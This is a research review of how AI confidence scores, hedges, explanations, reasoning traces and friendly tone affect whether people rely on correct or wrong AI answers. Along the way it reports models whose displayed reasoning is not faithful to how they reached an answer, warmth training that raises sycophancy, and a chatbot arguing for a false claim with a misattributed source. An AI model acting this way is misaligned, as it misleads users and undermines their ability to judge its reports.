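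A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for finding a mistake. If nine of ten answers are right and all ten are scored 90%, the score doesn't show which one is wrong. To measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers often use the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, as *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains. That chance is 50% for a score with no information and 100% for one that separates them perfectly.

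Confidence scores can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still mislead users about how likely an answer is to be correct. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a case in which confidence separates the two perfectly, even though every wrong answer has a confidence of 99%. This is possible if every right answer has a confidence of 100%, but a user who took the 99% at face value would accept all the mistakes.

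Poor calibration is easier to fix than confidence scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the answers a tool labels 90% confident are right 70% of the time, the company can relabel them as 70%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that corrections of this kind often work. But relabeling leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a user find the wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some sets of questions, an AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

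The woman with back pain needs both properties. She can use the order of the scores to choose which claim to check first, and their values to decide whether to check at all, since in the earlier example a check was worthwhile only if the chance of error was above 2.1%.

### When user and AI are unsure about the same questions

Even a good confidence score may not improve decisions if the user has nothing better to fall back on. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which is right on 80 of 100 questions, now labels 60 answers with 90% confidence and the other 40 with 65%. Of these, 54 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, so the labels are perfectly calibrated and informative. If the user accepts the first 60 answers, how many she gets right overall depends on what she does with the other 40.

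| What she does with the 40 doubtful answers | Right among the 40 | Right among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts them | 26 | 80 |
| Uses her own answer, which is right 40% of the time | 16 | 70 |
| Uses her own answer, but these questions are hard for her too, and she is right 25% of the time | 10 | 64 |
| Checks a source that gives her the right answer 85% of the time | 34 | 88 |

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues summarize, fits the third row. People accepted an AI's advice more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low. Low confidence is therefore a better reason to check an answer than to replace it with a guess.

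### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots can express doubt in words, and the wording may matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

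| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges shifted both in the same direction, but not significantly. These results don't establish that first-person hedges work better, because when the two wordings were compared directly, they differed significantly only in people's willingness to use the system.

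The results for individual answers even suggest that impersonal hedges had the stronger immediate effect. The next table shows how often people in each hedged group were correct.

| | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

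People who never saw hedges were correct on 33.0% of the questions the AI got wrong. The first-person group did somewhat better than this even when the AI's wrong answer had no hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" may have made people doubt only the answer it appeared in. The first-person group's lower willingness to use the AI is consistent with this, but the breakdown was exploratory.

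The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Hedging improved users' accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, randomly placed first-person hedges would lower their accuracy on hedged answers by about 2 percentage points, and impersonal hedges would lower it by about 9.

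Hedges led some people to look elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, most said it had trouble answering the question. A few thought the hedges were there to protect the company from blame. Users who believe that have little reason to treat a hedge as a warning about a particular answer.

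### Marking the answer, the step or the word

A single hedge or percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed signals with 192 people and eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw no signals. Another saw a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with its words shaded red, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

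| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI about 6 points more, whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't get better at judging when to rely on it. Red shading on a few words may have made the rest of the answer look approved, although the experiment didn't test this. Li and Aral's green and orange highlighting, by contrast, lowered trust.

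People checked answers less often when the interface marked reasoning steps. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without leaving the page. One participant didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information.

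Accuracy was about the same, so less checking isn't necessarily a loss. People who saw the diagram also searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people without marks showed no clear sign of doing so. But the researchers chose questions that are hard to look up. If the woman with back pain could settle her question on one official page, a diagram that kept her from opening it might do more harm.

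Besides their level of detail, the displays differed in how they estimated confidence and in their visual design. The researchers defend these two differences as realistic, but the red shading or the use of word probabilities could explain the extra agreement just as well as the focus on single words.

### Signals that point to the mistakes

Color coding did much better in a shopping test. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of SUVs and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Their preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), gives the detailed results.

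In the first experiment, which Schott and colleagues cite, 90 people compared pairs of cars using either a search engine or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long and did just as well on four ordinary pairs. The fifth pair included a car for which the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that pair, 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

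The second experiment gave 120 people an AI tool and three pairs of cars. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in green if their word probability was above 50% and in red otherwise. A third saw only the red marks. On the last pair, where the tool often made a mistake, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colors and 53% with red alone.

The colors worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colors asked a meaningful follow-up about the last pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. The colors added few unnecessary checks. On the previous pair, which the tool got right, 5 of 24 participants who saw colors asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 who saw plain text.

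The study's conditions were close to ideal, however. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair. Wrong numbers usually appeared in red, and asking again usually produced the right ones. A real tool might repeat the wrong numbers when asked again and show them in green.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's confidence signal is often wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The researchers counted a label as well calibrated if it was high for correct advice or low for incorrect advice, which is closer to separation than to calibration in the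 usual sense.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels. Every participant saw both kinds, so this compares puzzles rather than two tools, and differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the gap. The labels' effect is easier to see in people's changes of mind, calculated here from the published odds.

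| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, AI right: ended up right | 65% | 14% |
| Started right, AI wrong: ended up wrong | 32% | 12% |

The high and low confidence labels were right on eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, yet people followed them. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 out of 4). Ratings differed much less between well-calibrated and miscalibrated labels (2.21 versus 2.09). A company that judged its labels by user ratings might therefore be tempted to label all its advice high-confidence.

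Fregosi and colleagues think their participants may have sensed that some labels were inaccurate. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), however, participants struggled to notice poor calibration and trusted a miscalibrated AI about as much as a well-calibrated one. They accepted too much of the overconfident AI's advice and too little of the underconfident AI's.

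Poelitz and colleagues varied where the hedges appeared in recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and asked 210 people whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece. When the AI gave only its usual short message, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and the researchers added hedges to choices they knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

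A real tool can't reliably identify which of its choices are wrong. In one study, the hedges reflected the model's own confidence, which separated right choices from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. People deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

### What a model's "perhaps" is worth

Assistants often hedge without a calculated score, so the wording itself needs to be informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and estimated confidence from agreement among repeated answers. They then calculated each model's average confidence when it used phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely".

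These averages held up fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average error of 8 to 16 points depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error was 12 to 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. "Perhaps" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in an answer about back pain than in one about train times.

Different phrases also tended to go with similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked the phrases in roughly the same order across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge. Users may learn something from the presence of a hedge, but they should not infer much from the choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

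Readers also have their own sense of how much certainty a word expresses. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions that people had rated numerically in earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings each. "Toss-up" came out at 50% and "definite" at 99%. Models often used words such as "possible" for answers with much less uncertainty than people take those words to mean, so a reader might reject an answer that the model would have repeated nearly every time. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o.

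Duan and colleagues developed a method that learns from a model's past answers how often each expression of uncertainty accompanies a correct answer. An interface could use this method to replace the model's "possible" with the word people would use for the same probability. Liu and Cohan's findings suggest that the interface would need a separate set of replacements for each subject.

### Doubt in a long answer

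When a long answer makes a dozen claims, many of its sentences may have some mark of doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that turns these marks into a ranked list of points to check and highlights them in the text. Selecting a point opens a card that explains what might be wrong, such as a confusion between two places, and suggests how to check it. Users can set how much detail they want and how doubtful a point must be to appear.

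The study compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both estimated confidence the same way. Eighteen people used each version to read a long AI answer and choose five points to check before passing the answer to an imaginary teammate.

Participants finished in an average of 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 minutes with the labels. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on points that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also found the work less demanding with U-Lens. Their verdicts on the points they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them judge what they found.

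Mei and colleagues chose answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, that contained a fair number of errors. One participant described a list of 12 points. If a better model's answer contained only one mistake, at least 11 of the points in such a list would be false alarms, and the advantage over plain labels might shrink.

The list can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify an error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time checking the unmarked parts for anything the system had missed. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many unmarked errors participants overlooked.

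### Declining to answer

A tool can also withhold an answer when its confidence is too low. Users can overlook a red mark or a "perhaps", but they can't accept an answer they never see. If a wrong answer does some harm and declining does neither harm nor good, the tool should answer only if

chance of being right × benefit of a right answer > chance of being wrong × harm of a wrong one

If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. For film trivia, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, 50% is enough. This rule depends on calibration, because a tool that is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence would give doses it should withhold.

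Even when the numbers are sound, a tool that declines to give doubtful answers will withhold some right ones. In the 100-question example, withholding the 40 doubtful answers would block 14 wrong ones and 26 right ones. The user would gain if she then checked a good source, but she would lose if she guessed or asked a chatbot that answered everything. If the tool marked the answers as doubtful instead, she could still choose to accept them. The tool could also answer only part of a question, for example by telling her that acupuncture is low-risk and that it found no reliable figure for the number of sessions.

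People may need AI to signal uncertainty because they are less ready to admit ignorance once it has offered an answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment in which 44% of participants were willing to say they didn't know when they had no AI, compared with 3% when they had it. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, so the advice was evidently poor. Paying participants for accuracy raised the figures with AI only to 8% for admitting ignorance and 16% for accuracy. Because the AI gave advice, the results don't show whether people would say "I don't know" more often if it declined to answer.

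When uncertainty comes from an unclear question, the tool can ask what the user means instead of declining. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models usually went ahead even when their own uncertainty estimates were highest. An assistant that asked the woman whether her pain had lasted for days or months could give her a more relevant answer without making her interpret a percentage.

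## Explanations

Assistants usually give reasons with their answers. The woman with back pain may think the reasons that follow her "yes" describe how the model reached it, but the model may only have produced text that supports it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer, plausible if people find it clear and coherent, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. To help her decide whether to rely on the answer, an explanation has to give her a way to check whether it is right.

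### Three explanations of one wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The answer is no, since Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. These invented examples show three ways an assistant could support the wrong answer.

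| Type | Explanation | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Brazil is the largest country in South America by both area and population, and it has some of the continent's biggest cities. | Very little, because the statements are true but don't give Brazil's share |
| Checkable | Brazil has about 213 million people, and South America has about 440 million. | Divide one number by the other, get 48% and reject the answer |
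| Two-sided | For: Brazil has far more people than any of its neighbors. Against: the other countries have about 227 million people between them, more than Brazil. | Compare the arguments and notice that the one against settles the question |

With the checkable explanation, the user still depends on the two population figures, but she can look them up on an official page. An answer to the question about acupuncture is harder to check. At best, the explanation could quote and link to a passage from a medical review that compares patients who had acupuncture with patients who didn't. She could confirm that the review contains the passage, but she might not be able to judge whether the review is sound.

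### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI only says that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if it also draws the route, she can check much more quickly that the line crosses no walls. By this argument, an explanation's faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer matters little for a single decision, because the route is just as easy to check however the AI found it.

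The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted phrases are much less useful for deciding whether a film review is positive, because a critic can praise the special effects and still conclude that the film is terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI did better together than either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three they did better together even without explanations. Fok and Weld sorted these studies after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

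Even a checkable explanation may settle only part of a question. A route that crosses a wall shows the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one doesn't help much, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see routes to all three. Similarly, if the woman asks which treatment is best for her back, she can't check the answer from the evidence on acupuncture alone.

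*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five maze experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the choice was wrong.

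- **Harder task:** In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance.
- **Harder explanation:** Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than a drawn route in medium and large mazes. They were no better than showing the AI's choice alone.
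- **Obvious mistakes:** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher reward:** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.
- **Perceived value:** People put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow.

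These results fit the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile. A drawn route makes checking easier, the blue line makes the check more likely to reveal an error, and a larger bonus raises the loss from a mistake. However, the conditions were unusually favorable, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and recognizing a wall takes no expertise. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong medical answer may contain no visible flaw, or one that only a doctor would notice.

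People may also fail to act on what a checkable explanation shows them. With *PaperTrail*, the prototype that compares an answer's claims with those in research papers, people trusted the AI less than with a simpler display but relied on it about as much. This may be because some participants were short of time and made few changes to the AI's text.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

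Explanations that don't help people check an AI's answer can still make them accept it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the law school test experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed and two similar ones on beer and book reviews, with 1,626 people in all. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a short argument.

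Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlighted words added. Explanations by a human expert were not significantly better. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations seemed to help there when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already spot its mistakes.

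Kim and colleagues studied the explanations that chatbots give by default. In June 2024, they asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of those.

Participants then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Their final answer changed in only three of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. In two of the three, ChatGPT gave the right answer on the second try. Participants' confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight, so the extra conversation raised their confidence more often than it changed their answers.

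Participants' comments suggested that explanations, contradictions and sources affected their reliance. One person noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car and kept asking until they reached the right answer. Another accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and realized that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

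| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Final answer was correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct if the AI were right 90% of the time | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably sounded more likely. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and were about equally convincing for both. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, people rated how well they were justified at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

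Showing sources made people agree more often with the AI's right answers and less often with its wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The linked pages were also mostly accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong, so opening one had a good chance of revealing the mistake.

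If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would do best with both an explanation and sources. Explanations would improve accuracy mainly by reducing underreliance. People would still do worse than someone who accepted every answer, because they would reject about a fifth of the correct ones.

### Contradictions within an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in this experiment contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the population figures implied that the country's share was about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions mostly canceled the persuasive effect of the explanation.

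A contradiction can help because it shows that at least one statement is wrong, and a reader can spot it without knowing the subject or leaving the page, much as a person can see a line cross a wall in a maze. But designers can't count on a wrong answer coming with a contradiction. The other nine explanations for wrong answers had none, and a model that starts from a false claim can reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. For example, if an assistant gave Brazil's population as 300 million, its figures would support the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there.

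Readers also miss many flaws in explanations. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgment with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of cases with a planted contradiction but only 39% of cases with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Because the question prompted them to look for errors, people may notice fewer in everyday use.

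Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that six AI models wrote and that had no errors planted in them. A missing step is hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the screen. For example, someone with back pain can't easily tell that an explanation has left out the trials in which acupuncture didn't help.

Designers could have software mark contradictions to spare readers some of the work. When Park and colleagues repeatedly asked an AI checker to find the planted flaws, it caught the contradictions every time but identified missing steps in only 28% of attempts. More targeted instructions helped it find missing steps, but the most sensitive version also flagged half of the sound explanations.

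### Arguments for and against

A contrastive explanation gives the case for and against an answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this format with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which people wrote statements to fool others. One group had no help, and a second saw ten Wikipedia passages, which stood in for a search engine. A third saw a ChatGPT verdict with an explanation, a fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim without a single verdict, and a fifth saw both the passages and the verdict with its explanation.

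| Share of claims judged correctly | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The rows without a verdict show how people did on the same two sets of claims. Overall, people were right 74% of the time with one-sided explanations and 73% with the passages. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than those with no help. People given both the explanation and the passages took longer than those given only the passages, and were not clearly more accurate.

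Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's verdict was right. Without a verdict to accept, people had to choose between two arguments, and the model could argue well for a false claim. One claim included the false statement that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated this error and attributed it to Wikipedia when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it.

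By the figures in the table, people make fewer mistakes with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. For Wikipedia passages, the threshold is about 70%. These thresholds assume that people would behave the same way with a different AI and that all mistakes are equally serious.

People could sometimes tell that an explanation was wrong because its argument was weak. For example, ChatGPT occasionally called a claim true when asked to argue that it was false. When people saw one-sided explanations, contradictions made up about 41% of the reasons they gave for correctly rejecting a wrong one. The experiment used GPT-3.5 in 2023, and explanations from newer models may have fewer of these flaws.

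Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by explaining the second most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

### Displayed reasoning

Before answering, some models write a long series of intermediate steps called a reasoning trace, which chatbots often summarize for users. Research has found that models don't always follow the reasoning they display, so a trace may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, even if it looks like one.

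In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people answers to science and math problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but would struggle to solve the problems. Half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
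|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People with full traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. With either full traces or two-sided explanations, people accepted right answers at a rate about 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations could easily be chance. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of arguments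 for and against an answer had no clear effect on accuracy.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation showed how the AI reached its answer. They said the explanation helped them understand this in 83.0% of cases with one-sided arguments, compared with 56.5% with full traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments afterward, so those arguments couldn't have shown how the first model reached its answer.

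Full traces can also be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than raw traces from DeepSeek R1. *ReTrace* (2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams, which helped some people feel more confident that they understood the reasoning. Others became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check itself. Accuracy was high with both diagrams and raw text, but the questions were easy to check, so there was little room for a difference.

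Displayed reasoning can also lead people to neglect things they know but the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict which job candidates a company would hire. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers also showed them each candidate's score for personality fit, the most important of three factors, and told them that the AI didn't have this score.

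In that half, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. The improvement may have been smaller with reasoning partly because the reasoning had already raised accuracy slightly before people got the score. But the extra agreement shows that people who saw reasoning gave the AI more weight, even when they knew the AI lacked important information.

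The woman with back pain may be in a similar position. She knows which treatments she has tried and whether they helped, but the assistant has only what she has typed. Chen and colleagues suggest testing assistants that ask for such information before making a recommendation. That might help her more than a longer account of the model's reasoning.

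## Tone and apparent personality

An assistant could tell the woman with back pain "Traction is unlikely to help" or "I'm so sorry you're hurting! Traction is unlikely to help." The medical claim is the same, but she may be more likely to believe one version than the other.

Psychologists find that people judge each other largely by warmth (whether someone seems to have good intentions) and competence (whether they seem able to act on them). People judge software in much the same way. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) describes research in which people responded to compliments from a computer about as favorably as to compliments from a person. The paper also points out that a text chat has no face or tone of voice, so people may read more into the wording.

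Judgments based on manner are less reliable for software than for people. A person's manner is fairly stable and gives some indication of their intentions, but a company can change an assistant's manner with a paragraph of instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with its default manner and with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test. Manner and fluency are both poor guides to an assistant's competence.

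### Greetings and confident wording

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how such cues affect reliance in nine studies with 450 participants. People played a trivia game in which they saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero.

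Their preprint, *Rel-A.I* (2024), gives detailed results for three experiments with 50 people each.

| Cue | Change in reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +2.5% |
| "I can assist you with that." | +1.7% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | No clear change |
| Moderately confident wording from an agent that usually sounds unsure, compared with one that usually sounds sure | +5 points |
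| Moderately confident wording on a math question, compared with a law question | +9 points |
| Certain wording on a law question, compared with uncertain wording | +76 points |

In the preprint, opening with a polite greeting raised people's reliance on the AI by an average of 1.7%. The abstract of the published paper gives the increase as 30%, but in the preprint that figure is the gap between groups of participants, sorted by how much more competent they found the agent with greetings than the one without. The direct effect of greetings is therefore probably much closer to 2% than to 30%.

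Greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%. People who seem warmer often seem less competent, but Zhou and colleagues found no such trade-off for AI.

Confident wording affected reliance far more than friendliness did. On law questions, people relied on 83% of replies that sounded certain and 7% of those that sounded uncertain. The game exaggerates this effect because participants couldn't see the answer and had little other information to judge by. The results also don't show whether participants relied on the right answers.

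How an agent usually talks can affect how much people rely on a given phrase. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 20% more often when it came from a hesitant agent than from a confident one. They also liked the hesitant agent less, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. A company that makes its assistant express more doubt may therefore lose users.

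How a company describes its assistant may matter too. In two experiments, with 470 and 604 people, Kim and colleagues showed participants short videos that presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as useful tools, or as companions. The companion video led viewers to attribute more thoughts and feelings to the models. The machine video led viewers to rely less on answers that contained inconsistencies.

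### Friendlier wording and less accurate models

Warmth can increase overreliance in two ways. Users may accept the same wrong answer more readily when it sounds friendly, as they did with Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot. Training a model to be friendlier may also make it less accurate.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. The instructions, given in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, called for empathy, reassurance and words such as "we". The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

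| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Questions that invite common false beliefs | 8.4 points |
| Questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |
| Average across all four sets | 7.4 points |
| Same questions, with the user expressing sadness | 11.9 points |
| Same questions, with the user stating a wrong belief | 11 points |

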